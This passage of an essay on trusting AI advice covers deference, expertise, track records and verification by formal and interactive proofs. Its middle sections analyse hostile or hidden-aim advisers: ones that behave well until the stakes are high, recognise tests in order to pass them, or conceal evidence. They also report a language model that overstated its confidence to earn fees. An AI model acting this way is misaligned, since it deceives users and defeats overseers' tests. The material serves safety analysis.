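Weighing also requires people to know how good their own judgement is. An officer who is right 80 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 97 will calculate that the machine is probably wrong whenever they disagree, overrule it, and make 20 errors in 100 instead of the machine's 5. Pre-emption protects people from this mistake, so it may be the better policy for those who cannot weigh advice well, even if an ideal reasoner would do better by weighing.

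Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to machines and rejects pre-emption. He argues that a strong record can lead people to assume that a machine has already considered everything they know. He adds that machines show no hesitation or self-doubt to warn people of an error, and that a doctor who drops their own medical reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no reasoning left to build on. In its place he recommends deferring by default, except in four situations:

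- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The first two exceptions fit the arithmetic well because both are reasons to lower *a*. The third is less clear-cut. If two equally good machines disagree and the officer must choose, their advice cancels out and the officer's own view decides. The fourth is the most useful, as with the doctor who knows about a patient's blood thinners. It is also the hardest to apply, because a person who cannot follow the machine's reasoning often cannot tell what it considered. Lange suggests giving the system the missing fact and asking again, which takes little time if the system is a chatbot. Without a limit like this, almost anyone who dislikes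 a piece of advice could find something the machine might have missed and use it as a reason to reject the advice.

Lange thought that few systems in 2025 would easily meet his conditions for being an authority, though well-tested medical imaging programs came close. Other philosophers have argued about whether a machine can be an expert at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, and that a system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar criticism by saying that AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. The officer can leave this dispute open, because the odds depend on how often the machine is right, whatever one calls it. The dispute matters more for whether officers have a duty to follow the machine, and hence whether anyone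 may blame an officer who didn't. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people still have towards those who know better if pre-emption is false.

### How a novice can know that an adviser is good

So far the officer has known that the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, but people who lack an adviser's knowledge may find it hard to establish such a figure. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considered a layman who has not done the expert's research, could not do it, and cannot judge the expert's evidence or perhaps understand it. Hardwig argued that the layman can still rationally believe the expert, because one can have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons. No one can look into everything, since "intellect is too small and life too short". If it were irrational to rely on experts, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational,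 and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took about 50 more, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about an illness and self-diagnoses will usually do worse than one who defers to a doctor. The layman may raise objections, but has to let the expert judge whether they are good.

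Hardwig's account needs some changes before it applies to machines. He says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For Thompson's chess table, it ends with a procedure that anyone can follow, though nobody has a reason for each move. For a trained model, there may be no one who has evidence for a particular recommendation apart from the fact that the model made it. The user then needs good reasons to think that the model is usually right, rather than good reasons to think that it has good reasons for its recommendation.

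Goldman thought Hardwig had made trust in experts sound blind, and asked what evidence a novice could find. He considered a novice who must judge between two rival experts without the time or ability to become an expert first. The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, check their credentials and other assessments of their expertise, look for bias, and examine their track records.

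Listening to arguments is useful even to a novice who cannot judge their content. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that a quick and smooth reply is a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give one too. It is weaker still with language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a visible chain of thought encourages people to think a chatbot knows more than they do. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) applies Goldman's problem to choosing between AI systems.

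Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, though a novice seems to need an expert's knowledge to tell which of the expert's answers were correct. Goldman's solution is that answers can become easy to check later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A novice who sees an adviser get many such predictions right, especially ones with many possible answers, can infer that the adviser knows something, even if the novice never learns what it is.

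Checking an adviser's track record works well for navigating ships, because a novice can see whether a ship ran aground. It works less well in medicine, where a patient who recovers after following advice might have recovered anyway, so the novice has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. It may not work at all for advice about rare events. The novice also has to collect the record before deciding whether to follow the advice. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the court to research an expert witness.

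It also matters who compiled the track record. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference might partly reflect which drugs each group chose to study. Still, it is a good reason for someone other than the seller to measure a machine's accuracy.

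### Reliability without access to the reasoning

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that reliability can justify trust in a computation that nobody can follow. They wrote about computer simulations, but say that much of the argument extends to other uses of computers. They call a computation opaque to a person who lacks the time or memory to access and check all the steps that justify its result.

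Durán and Formanek compare trusting a computation that people cannot follow to proving a statement about all whole numbers. Nobody can examine every whole number, but mathematicians prove such statements using methods they have grounds to trust. Similarly, people can trust the result of a computation if they have good grounds to think that computations of this kind usually give correct results. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such grounds: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. Verification tests whether the program calculates correctly, and validation tests whether its results match the world. Robustness analysis tests whether a result survives changes in the assumptions.

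Three of the four do not rely on a track record, which is an advantage when the next case may be unlike the last. Engineers could have found the fault in Ariane 5's software before any flight by verifying the software against the speeds the new rocket would reach. Each of the four requires someone to understand something, such as the program, the test or the subject, but that person need not be the one who follows the advice, and can do the work long before the deadline.

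The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that counting correct results isn't enough. Durán illustrates the objection with a face-recognition program that has correctly identified a great many suspects and then picks out an innocent person. One error hardly changes the program's accuracy, but Humphreys held that even a statistically insignificant error can be serious enough to undermine a program's claim to provide knowledge. Durán replies that such errors arise when one of the grounds for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he proposes conditions under which people should suspend or revise their trust.

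For someone deciding how to act, the rule already covers part of the objection, because a disastrous error increases *L* and can make following the advice wrong at any fixed level of accuracy below 100 per cent. But it is still difficult to learn how often disasters occur. A machine that gives disastrous advice in 3 per cent of cases has about a one in 20 chance of getting through 100 cases without a disaster. So although a clean record of that length is good evidence that the machine is usually right, it is weak evidence that the machine is safe when one disaster would outweigh a hundred successes.

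### Intellectual debt

Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) uses the title phrase for what people take on when they accept answers first and leave the explanations for later. This debt can be well worth taking on, since it would be unreasonable to refuse a life-saving drug just because nobody knew how it worked. Zittrain worries that machine learning extends it to almost every field at once.

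Part of the worry is about unusual cases, where a theory would help people predict what a system will do. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat in ways no person would notice, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with very high confidence. People could not have predicted this from the recogniser's good record on ordinary photographs.

Systems can also go wrong by affecting each other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using simple pricing rules for the same book about flies. One set its price at 99.83 per cent of the other's, and the other set its price at about 127 per cent of the first one's. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent each round, until the cheaper copy cost more than $1.7 million. The officer's calculation has the same limitation, because it considers only one ship and one machine. If every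 ship in a strait follows the same machine, they may all make the same mistake on the same night.

Zittrain worries most that people will stop looking for explanations at all. Bainbridge warned of a similar loss in individual users, whose skills can fade. Suppose that after years of following the machine, the officer's own accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 60. The odds in favour of the machine in a disagreement rise from 4.75 to almost 13, so under the rule the officer has even more reason to follow it. The chance that both are wrong when they agree also rises, from 1.3 to 3.4 per cent. Each decision to follow the machine may be rational, even though together they leave the officer less able to catch an error. Someone setting a policy for many voyages should take this loss of skill into account, perhaps by having officers write down their own choice before they see the machine's. Lange expects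 that his exceptions would also keep experts in practice, since experts would have to stay alert for them. This seems optimistic if the exceptions are rare.

Zittrain wants society to keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers, rather than refuse them, and to let academics examine the data and programs behind them. He is content to use a pizza recipe without knowing why it works. He is much more cautious about health, where explanations matter most and good answers are hardest to resist.

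### Whether the person can give reasons

An old objection is that a rational person must be able to give reasons for what they do. Michels, in a teaching handout on medical AI, states it as an argument about responsibility. A diagnosis is responsible only if it is possible to give reasons for it, and an opaque system makes it impossible to give suitable ones. If this is right, an officer who turns to port and can give no reason except the machine's recommendation has not acted rationally, even if the ship passes safely.

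But the officer can also say that the machine has been right 95 per cent of the time on passages like this one, that the officer has been right 80 per cent of the time, that the two mistakes would be about equally bad, and that there was no time to check. Those are reasons for following the advice, although they don't explain why port is the deeper side. Goldman similarly distinguishes having an expert's reasons for a conclusion from having reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good. The objection does succeed against an officer who turns to port out of habit and knows nothing of the machine's record, because that officer may be just as safe but has no good reason to give.

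A related objection is that people should think for themselves, which Kant made a basic rule for avoiding error. The officer did think for themselves about whom to trust, though they relied on advice for the depth of the water. *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* (2025) likewise finds no real tension between inquiring independently and deferring to authorities for knowledge one cannot acquire oneself.

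The demand for reasons is harder to meet when the decision affects someone else. In *Rational Opacity*, an essay published by the United Nations University in May 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala considers people denied a loan, a welfare benefit or parole by an AI system. If nobody can explain the refusal, they have no meaningful way to appeal. He argues that a decision can be statistically optimal and still unjust if no one can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

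The official may still have acted rationally, since following the system may well have led to fewer mistakes, but fewer mistakes may not be enough to justify a decision to the person who bears its consequences. A prisoner who hears that the system is right 95 times in 100 cannot tell which fact to dispute to show that their case is one of the other five. Parole decisions can often wait a few days, though, so a board may have time for checks that the officer approaching the shoal does not.

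## Advice from a machine whose motives are unknown

The officer approaching the shoal could treat the machine's errors as accidental. Suppose instead there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the machine so that it will recommend the wrong side tonight, when the ship is carrying a valuable cargo. A saboteur would not have changed its advice on earlier passages, so the log still shows 95 correct recommendations in 100. But the chance that the machine is right when it disagrees with the officer falls from 83 per cent to 60. If the chance of tampering is above about 16 per cent, the officer should ignore the machine even when the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

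A longer log would not help, because a sound machine and a sabotaged one would both have produced it. A hostile adviser can save its errors for the passage where they do most harm, whereas ordinary faults can occur on any passage. A machine can also be hostile without sabotage, if a company trains it to favour the company's products or if training leaves it with an aim that nobody intended. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1980s, with human advisers in mind.

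### What an adviser with other aims can credibly say

Economists call advice cheap talk when the adviser gives up nothing to offer it and the listener cannot verify it before acting. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a better-informed adviser's aims differ from the listener's, the adviser in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

For example, suppose a machine can calculate how much a factory should spend on repairs, and every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be right. The machine's maker sells the parts, so the machine aims for spending 10 above the right amount, and the factory's owner knows this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between actual spending and that side's preferred amount. If the owner believed exact figures, the machine would add 10 to each. If the owner subtracted 10 to correct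 for this, the machine would add 20, so no exact figure can be credible.

The machine can still credibly tell the owner whether the right amount is below or above 30. The owner then spends the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. When the right amount is exactly 30, the machine aims for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Its target is closer to 15 when the right amount is below 30 and closer to 65 when it is above, so the machine never gains by lying. If it aimed only 1 too high, it could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. If it aimed 25 or more too high, it could convey nothing.

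With some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel also showed that the listener does better as the two sides' aims become more similar. But similar aims do not guarantee this, because the theorem, as stated in lecture slides from Columbia University, also allows every smaller number of ranges, down to a single range that covers everything. In that last case the advice tells the listener nothing, which may happen when nobody expects it to mean anything, since the adviser then has no reason to make it informative.

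A choice between port and starboard leaves less room for compromise. A machine that wants the ship aground will name the wrong side if the officer always follows its advice, and the right side if the officer always does the opposite. In the only stable outcome, its advice carries no information, so the officer should decide alone. But the officer would have to know that the machine was hostile, just as the owner had to know that the other machine aimed 10 too high.

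### A friend or an enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, dropped the assumption that the listener knows the adviser's motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the listener to choose well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Claiming to be a friend is useless because an enemy would claim it too, so an adviser can show that it is reliable only by what it does. An enemy that lies at once does a little harm and loses its influence, but it can instead tell the truth until it has built a reputation, then lie when more is at stake.

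Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that an adviser is a friend, who always gives good advice, and a 0.1 chance that it is an enemy, who gives good advice on the first nine decisions and bad advice on the tenth and last. After nine correct pieces of advice, the chance that the adviser is a friend is still 0.9, because an enemy would have given the same advice. If following good advice on the last decision gains 100 and following bad advice loses 1,000, the expected value of following it is 90 minus 100, or minus 10, so the listener should decline despite the adviser's perfect record.

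Let *f* be the chance, before any advice is given, that the machine is a friend, and let *t* be the chance that an enemy would give correct advice all nine times. After nine correct pieces of advice, the chance that the machine is a friend is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*t*). The table keeps *f* at 0.9 and varies *t*.

| Chance that an enemy would have been truthful nine times | Chance of a friend after nine correct pieces of advice | Value of following the tenth |
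|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | −10 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 0 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 42 |
| 0.2% (an enemy lies at random half the time) | 99.98% | almost 100 |

The record is the same in every row, but what it shows about motive depends on how the listener assumes an enemy would have behaved, and the record contains no evidence about that. Someone who assumes that enemies habitually lie will mistakenly treat nine correct answers as overwhelming evidence that the machine is not an enemy. People make the same mistake when they play such games for money.

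An enemy that always waited would gain nothing in this example, because a listener who understood the situation would refuse the tenth piece of advice. The enemy may therefore do better to lie earlier some of the time, and a clean record would then be some evidence that the adviser is not an enemy. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) analyzes a case of this kind, in which a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. A more capable candidate is worth 1 if they follow the policy the board wants and 0 if they don't. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that this candidate shares its aims.

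For a single term the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms it appoints the capable one at least four times, because even a candidate with other aims behaves well for the first three to keep the post. During those terms the board's estimate of the chance that the candidate shares its aims stays at one in three, since both types act alike. In the fourth term a candidate with other aims misbehaves half the time, so good conduct raises the estimate to one in two. In the last term such a candidate does as they please. The board still does well, because each of the first three terms is worth 1 instead of 0.5. Following an adviser whose motives are in doubt can be sensible for as long as a hostile one would have reason to behave well.

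As Goldman argued, a long record of sound advice is still good evidence of ability. That is less reassuring when the adviser's motive is in doubt, because a competent enemy is more dangerous than an ignorant one. A machine that isn't plotting can pose the same problem. If training has left a model with a tendency to advise well in ordinary cases and badly in rare, important ones, its record will look just as good as a reliable model's.

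*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who is unsure of an AI agent's honesty and ability. She can do a task herself or pay the agent a fee to attempt it. The fee is less than doing the task herself would cost. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one tries to collect as many fees as possible and is paid even if it fails. If the user doesn't hire the agent, she never learns whether it would have succeeded, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by dissuading her.

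In one analysis of a two-round game, truthful reporting by strategic agents is never stable. If the user believed that every agent reported truthfully, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation for honesty.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, such reporting destroys 68 per cent of what the user could have gained from hiring the agent. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover only 29 per cent of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the rest of the information. The experiment gave the model a reason to exaggerate, so it shows how a model may act on such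 an incentive but not how often models have one in ordinary use.

### Chess with an unknown adviser

The chess table in Toronto was known to give the best move. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a game in which the player doesn't know whether the adviser is trying to help. The adviser is an oracle, a machine that can affect the world only by sending and receiving messages. At the start, chance assigns the player either an oracle that tries to help the player win or one that tries to make the player lose. Both oracles play far better than the player and the opponent. The player knows the odds of getting each one, and the harmful oracle is likely enough that always ignoring the advice is better than always obeying it.

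The paper sets out a plan in the hope that someone else would carry it out. Programs would first play every role, including the player's, so that they could learn from millions of games. People could play later. The player would choose a move before hearing from the oracle, and could then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle had proposed, which would show whether the advice had any influence. The main result would be the lowest probability of a friendly oracle at which a good player listens at all. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news about future machines than one of 20 per cent.

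In one simple case, a prize is behind one of *N* doors and the oracle knows which. A player who guesses wins with probability 1/*N*. A player who follows the oracle wins whenever it is friendly, so following it is better than guessing if the probability that it is friendly exceeds 1/*N*. With 100 doors and a 2 per cent chance that the oracle is friendly, following it doubles the player's chance of winning, even though it is almost certainly hostile.

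The case for following the oracle assumes that the player cannot judge the advice or the doors at all. The officer is right in 80 per cent of passages without help, so the officer's threshold was about 84 per cent, far above the 50 per cent that a two-door game would suggest. The case also assumes that every wrong door is equally harmless. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one of the other 99 doors hides a trap that loses the player 100. A hostile oracle will name that door. Following an oracle with a 2 per cent chance of being friendly then loses 96 on average, while a random guess breaks even.

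A chess player in a nearly hopeless position may reasonably take advice from a probable enemy, because the player has little left to lose. Miller and colleagues wanted to keep such positions out of the experiment, since they would learn little about how to handle the advice from a player who obeys it blindly.

They also describe a case in which a correct tip does prove that the oracle is friendly. A player opens two doors out of many and gets a tip from the oracle before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle names the door with the great prize first. An enemy would never do so, because all it could gain from the player's trust is to keep the small prize from them. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second tip.

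A correct first tip no longer separates friends from enemies if the game also has a trap that goes off only when the player opens it second and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. An enemy will then give away the prize to earn the player's trust. Good advice therefore proves friendship only when an enemy would lose more by giving it than it could later gain from being trusted. Nine correct answers on small matters don't prove friendship if the tenth decision is big enough.

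### Moves that look good

A friendly oracle also has to convince the player, and the best move may not be convincing. Perfect play in chess endings often looks strange, as Berliner and Day found when the table kept separating its king and rook. A player who suspects that the oracle is an enemy has good reason to reject a strange move. Miller and colleagues therefore point out that a friend may have to suggest moves that both are strong and look strong to the player. If the best move looks like a blunder and the second-best looks sensible, the friend may have to recommend the second-best, so suspicion can leave the player with a worse move even when the adviser is honest.

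An enemy oracle works under a similar constraint, because obviously bad moves would give it away. It needs moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, so it has to know how people see the board as well as how to play chess. This is risky, because if the opponent fails to punish a bad move, the player may notice what was wrong with it and stop listening. If the oracle gives too much good advice to gain trust, the player may reach a position strong enough to win without it.

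Honest advisers outside chess can face the same pressure. Morris (1997) describes a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest view on one policy matches that of many racists. Stating that view would lead to a better decision now, but the policy maker would then think the social scientist more likely to be racist and give less weight to later advice. The social scientist may therefore lie so that later advice can still help the policy maker. A medical program might likewise avoid recommending its maker's drug even when that drug is the best one.

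In Morris's model, an honest adviser can tell the truth if the present decision matters enough compared with later ones. If it matters too little, the advice conveys no information. This result applies when the bad adviser is biased in a known direction, like the seller of parts. When the bad adviser wants the opposite of whatever the listener wants, telling the truth improves an honest adviser's reputation. An honest machine therefore probably has a stronger incentive to shade its advice when people suspect it of commercial or political bias than when they suspect it of sabotage.

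### Carelessness and concealment

The 0.9 in the example is invented, and real machines do not come with such a figure. A bad recommendation also does not prove a bad motive. Suppose one machine wrongly recommends port because it ignored a warning that its chart was out of date. It was careless, but it was still doing the officer's task. Another machine has data showing that port is dangerous, but reports that port is safe because it has a hidden aim of its own, to run the ship aground.

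A track record is better evidence about a careless adviser than about one that conceals its aim. A careless adviser has no reason to take more care when little is at stake, so its carelessness should show up in the log, and the officer's arithmetic applies. An adviser that conceals its aim would give good advice in those cases, so the log would not reveal the problem.

Finding no concealment is only weak evidence that there is none, because successful concealment would leave little to find. Chen and colleagues trained models to exploit hints, and the models rarely mentioned the hints in their chains of thought. Such omissions do not prove concealment, since a model can leave something out without aiming to hide it.

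### Precautions and where they fail

One precaution is to ask a second adviser. Suppose each of two advisers independently has a 0.9 chance of being a friend, and that on the last decision, a choice between two options, friends are always right and enemies always wrong. If the advisers agree, the chance that they are right is 81 in 82, and following them is worth about 87, compared with minus 10 for following one adviser alone. If they disagree, the listener should follow neither. But if the second adviser is a copy of the first, its agreement adds no information and the value stays at minus 10. Using models from different companies presumably helps, but nobody can measure how much from their records, because enemies with a common aim would all give correct advice until the last decision.

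Miller and colleagues suggest a variant in which the player hears from friendly and hostile oracles at once without knowing which is which, perhaps while the oracles debate each other's proposals. Unlike people who consult several commercial models, the player at least knows that one of the oracles is honest.

Another precaution is to test the adviser on questions whose answers the tester already knows. A hostile adviser that cannot tell tests from real decisions must either lie in some tests or tell the truth about real decisions. However, the tests have to come before any real decisions. If one important decision in five is secretly a test and a hostile adviser lies whenever the stakes seem high, its first lie has an 80 per cent chance of being about a real decision.

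Testing beforehand fails if an enemy machine recognises the test. If it does so nine times in ten and then answers truthfully, a pass raises the chance that the machine is a friend only from 90 to 90.9 per cent (second row of the table). A good test must look as important as the real decision, yet be harmless and have a known answer. Such a test is hardest to arrange for the decisions that matter most. People could train Wiener's war machine, and test its motives, only on war games.

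A listener could also follow only advice they understand. This protects them if they can explain why a move is right and would notice a false step. But it takes time, and it gives up the advantage of advisers like the chess table, whose best moves the masters could not explain. A hostile adviser could also exploit the rule by giving bad advice that seems to make sense. For example, Miller and colleagues imagine an oracle that helps design a bridge and proposes changes that seem beneficial but hide a flaw.

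Even a sound explanation can mislead by what it leaves out. A hostile medical adviser could correctly explain why one treatment works and never mention a better one. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a mathematical study of delegating to an AI of unknown alignment, analyses a case in which a hostile AI does best by reporting that useful evidence is uninformative. The listener then receives no recommendation to check for faults.

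The remaining precaution is to limit how much the listener can lose on a single decision. In the example, the last piece of advice is worth following if the possible loss is below 900. If the listener can cap the loss at 500, perhaps by trying the plan at half the scale or keeping it reversible, and the possible gain stays at 100, following the advice is worth 90 minus 50, or 40. A cap also makes waiting less attractive to an enemy. If its good advice has already gained the listener 600, one loss of 500 cannot cancel that gain.

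A common approach is to start with small decisions and move to larger ones. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives a theory of this approach for the reverse case, in which the adviser doubts the motives of the person advised. When the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes that grow over time, and a larger conflict calls for a smaller start and faster growth. A person whose aims differ from the adviser's often behaves well early on because larger decisions lie ahead. But the stakes are set so that this person is tempted at each step and sometimes gives in, so continued good behaviour is evidence that the person shares the adviser's aims.

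If the same reasoning carries over to a doubtful adviser, raising the stakes step by step builds justified trust only if a hostile adviser would sometimes use a smaller opportunity to do harm. A hostile adviser patient enough to wait for the largest decision will pass every earlier step. Capping the loss from each decision also doesn't limit the total loss. If a model advises a million people who can each lose at most 500, they can still lose 500 million in total on the same day. In an emergency, nobody can choose the stakes, so the first decision where an adviser's motives matter may also be the largest.

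## What can be checked before the deadline

An adviser's motives matter much less when people can check the advice. For example, they can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, even if an enemy supplied it.

Multiplying a proposed square root by itself shows whether it is correct only because "square root" has an exact meaning. The square root of 2 has no exact decimal form, so the checker must also know how much error is acceptable. Squaring 1.414 gives 1.999396, which passes if the square may be off by a thousandth but fails if it may be off by only a ten-thousandth.

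### Checking against finding

The gap between checking and finding an answer can be much wider in logic puzzles. Suppose a control panel has 100 switches and a list of 400 rules. Each rule names positions for three switches, such as "4 on, 9 off or 23 on", and is met if at least one of them is in its named position. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to set the switches so that every rule is met. A person can check a machine's answer by looking up at most 1,200 positions, which takes 20 minutes at one a second. Trying every possible setting of the panel, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years. Good programs skip most settings and often solve much larger puzzles, but no known method is fast for all of them.

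Here a setting counts as right if it satisfies the list of rules. If the list leaves out that switches 4 and 9 together start a fire, a dangerous setting can pass.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group of 300. This problem, 3-SAT and tens of thousands of others are equivalent, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. P versus NP is the question of whether such a method exists. P is the set of problems a computer can solve in reasonable time, and NP is the set whose proposed solutions it can check in reasonable time. "Reasonable" means that the time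 grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Until October 2026, many researchers made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that for some constant *c* greater than 0, every method for 3-SAT with *n* switches needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a method that refutes this. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's method grows like *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*). As *n* increases, this shrinks as a fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any *c* greater than 0.

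Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of its method using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The paper's page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". But people came to understand the method fairly quickly. Two computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another simplification a month later.

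The discovery doesn't help anyone solve a real puzzle. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method still tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, more than any computer could store. The discovery also gives nothing new for some related problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. But it shows that experts can be wrong about how hard it is to find a solution, even after decades of work.

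P versus NP remains open. Fortnow believes the two differ and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". That forecast may be too cautious. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP on the same day in November. Researchers had regarded this counterpart as a warm-up for the original problem since the late 1970s. Checking a solution would remain as easy as it is now whether or not P equals NP. If they are equal, finding one might become easy too, although Fortnow points out that the method could be too slow to use.

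Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding one. A machine can prove that a puzzle has a solution by showing one, but it has no equally simple way to prove that none exists. Someone can add up the length of a proposed tour of 50 cities in a minute without being able to tell whether a shorter one exists. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some collections of arithmetic problems, detecting an AI's wrong answers is strictly harder than solving the problems. This can happen when a question has many right answers, because someone who knows one of them may be unable to tell whether a different answer is also right.

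### Proofs that a small program can check

A formal proof can show that something doesn't exist, as well as that it does. Lean checks such a proof with a small program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person who trusts this program doesn't need to read or understand the steps, even if they fill 17 million lines, as in the Riemann proof. They still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

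People have to read the formal statement themselves because the program might be checking the wrong one. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch writes that the issue is people or machines mistranslating a theorem into Lean, so that Lean verifies something else, rather than bugs in Lean itself. *FaithSieve* (2026) makes the same point about the individual steps of a proof. Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement of the 3-SAT result and found that it expresses the intended theorem, with a slightly weaker bound.

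A proof can also pass when the explanation that comes with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. When they told the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the proof passed. A user who saw only that the proof passed could have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

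Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, including a Lean estimate that is weaker than the written one and rests on a different calculation. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean version, but it does not guarantee that a step borrowed from the written proof is correct.

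Formal proofs take time, 17 hours in the Navier–Stokes case, but engineers can often prepare them long before a deadline. They might prove that a navigation program never recommends a route over water charted at less than ten metres. The officer approaching the shoal would then not have to check that property. But nobody can prove that the program's routes are safe until someone has defined "safe" exactly.

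### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks unpredictable questions of a powerful prover, whom the checker need not trust. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look the same, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who sees two colours is always right. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, with about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the balls differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

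A checker can use random questions in a similar way to test a claim that a logic puzzle has no solution. The prover states how many solutions there are, which may be zero, and the checker tests that number. Take a tiny puzzle with two switches, *x* and *y*, each 1 for on and 0 for off, and one rule, that at least one must be on. The formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when a setting obeys the rule and 0 when it doesn't. Adding it up over all four settings therefore gives the number of solutions, which is 3. The checker can confirm this total as follows:

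1. The prover adds up the formula over both positions of *y* and sends the result, *x* + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for *x*, gets 1 and 2, and sees that they add up to 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 5. Since *x* + 1 is then 6, the original formula with *x* = 5 should add up to 6 over both positions of *y*.
3. The prover sends the original formula with *x* = 5, which is 5 − 4*y*. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for *y*, gets 5 and 1, and sees that they add up to 6.
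4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 7. The prover's formula gives −23. The checker works out *x* + *y* − *xy* for 5 and 7, also gets −23, and accepts.

A prover who falsely claims 4 solutions has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2*x* + 1. The true and false formulas are both straight lines, so they meet at most once. If the checker picks at random from a million numbers, the chance of hitting the point where they meet is at most one in a million. Otherwise the prover has to defend a false total in the next round, where the same thing happens. At the end, the checker's own calculation exposes the lie.

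Trying all four settings is quicker for two switches, but for 100 switches the checker needs 100 rounds with somewhat longer formulas, instead of having to try 2¹⁰⁰ settings. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

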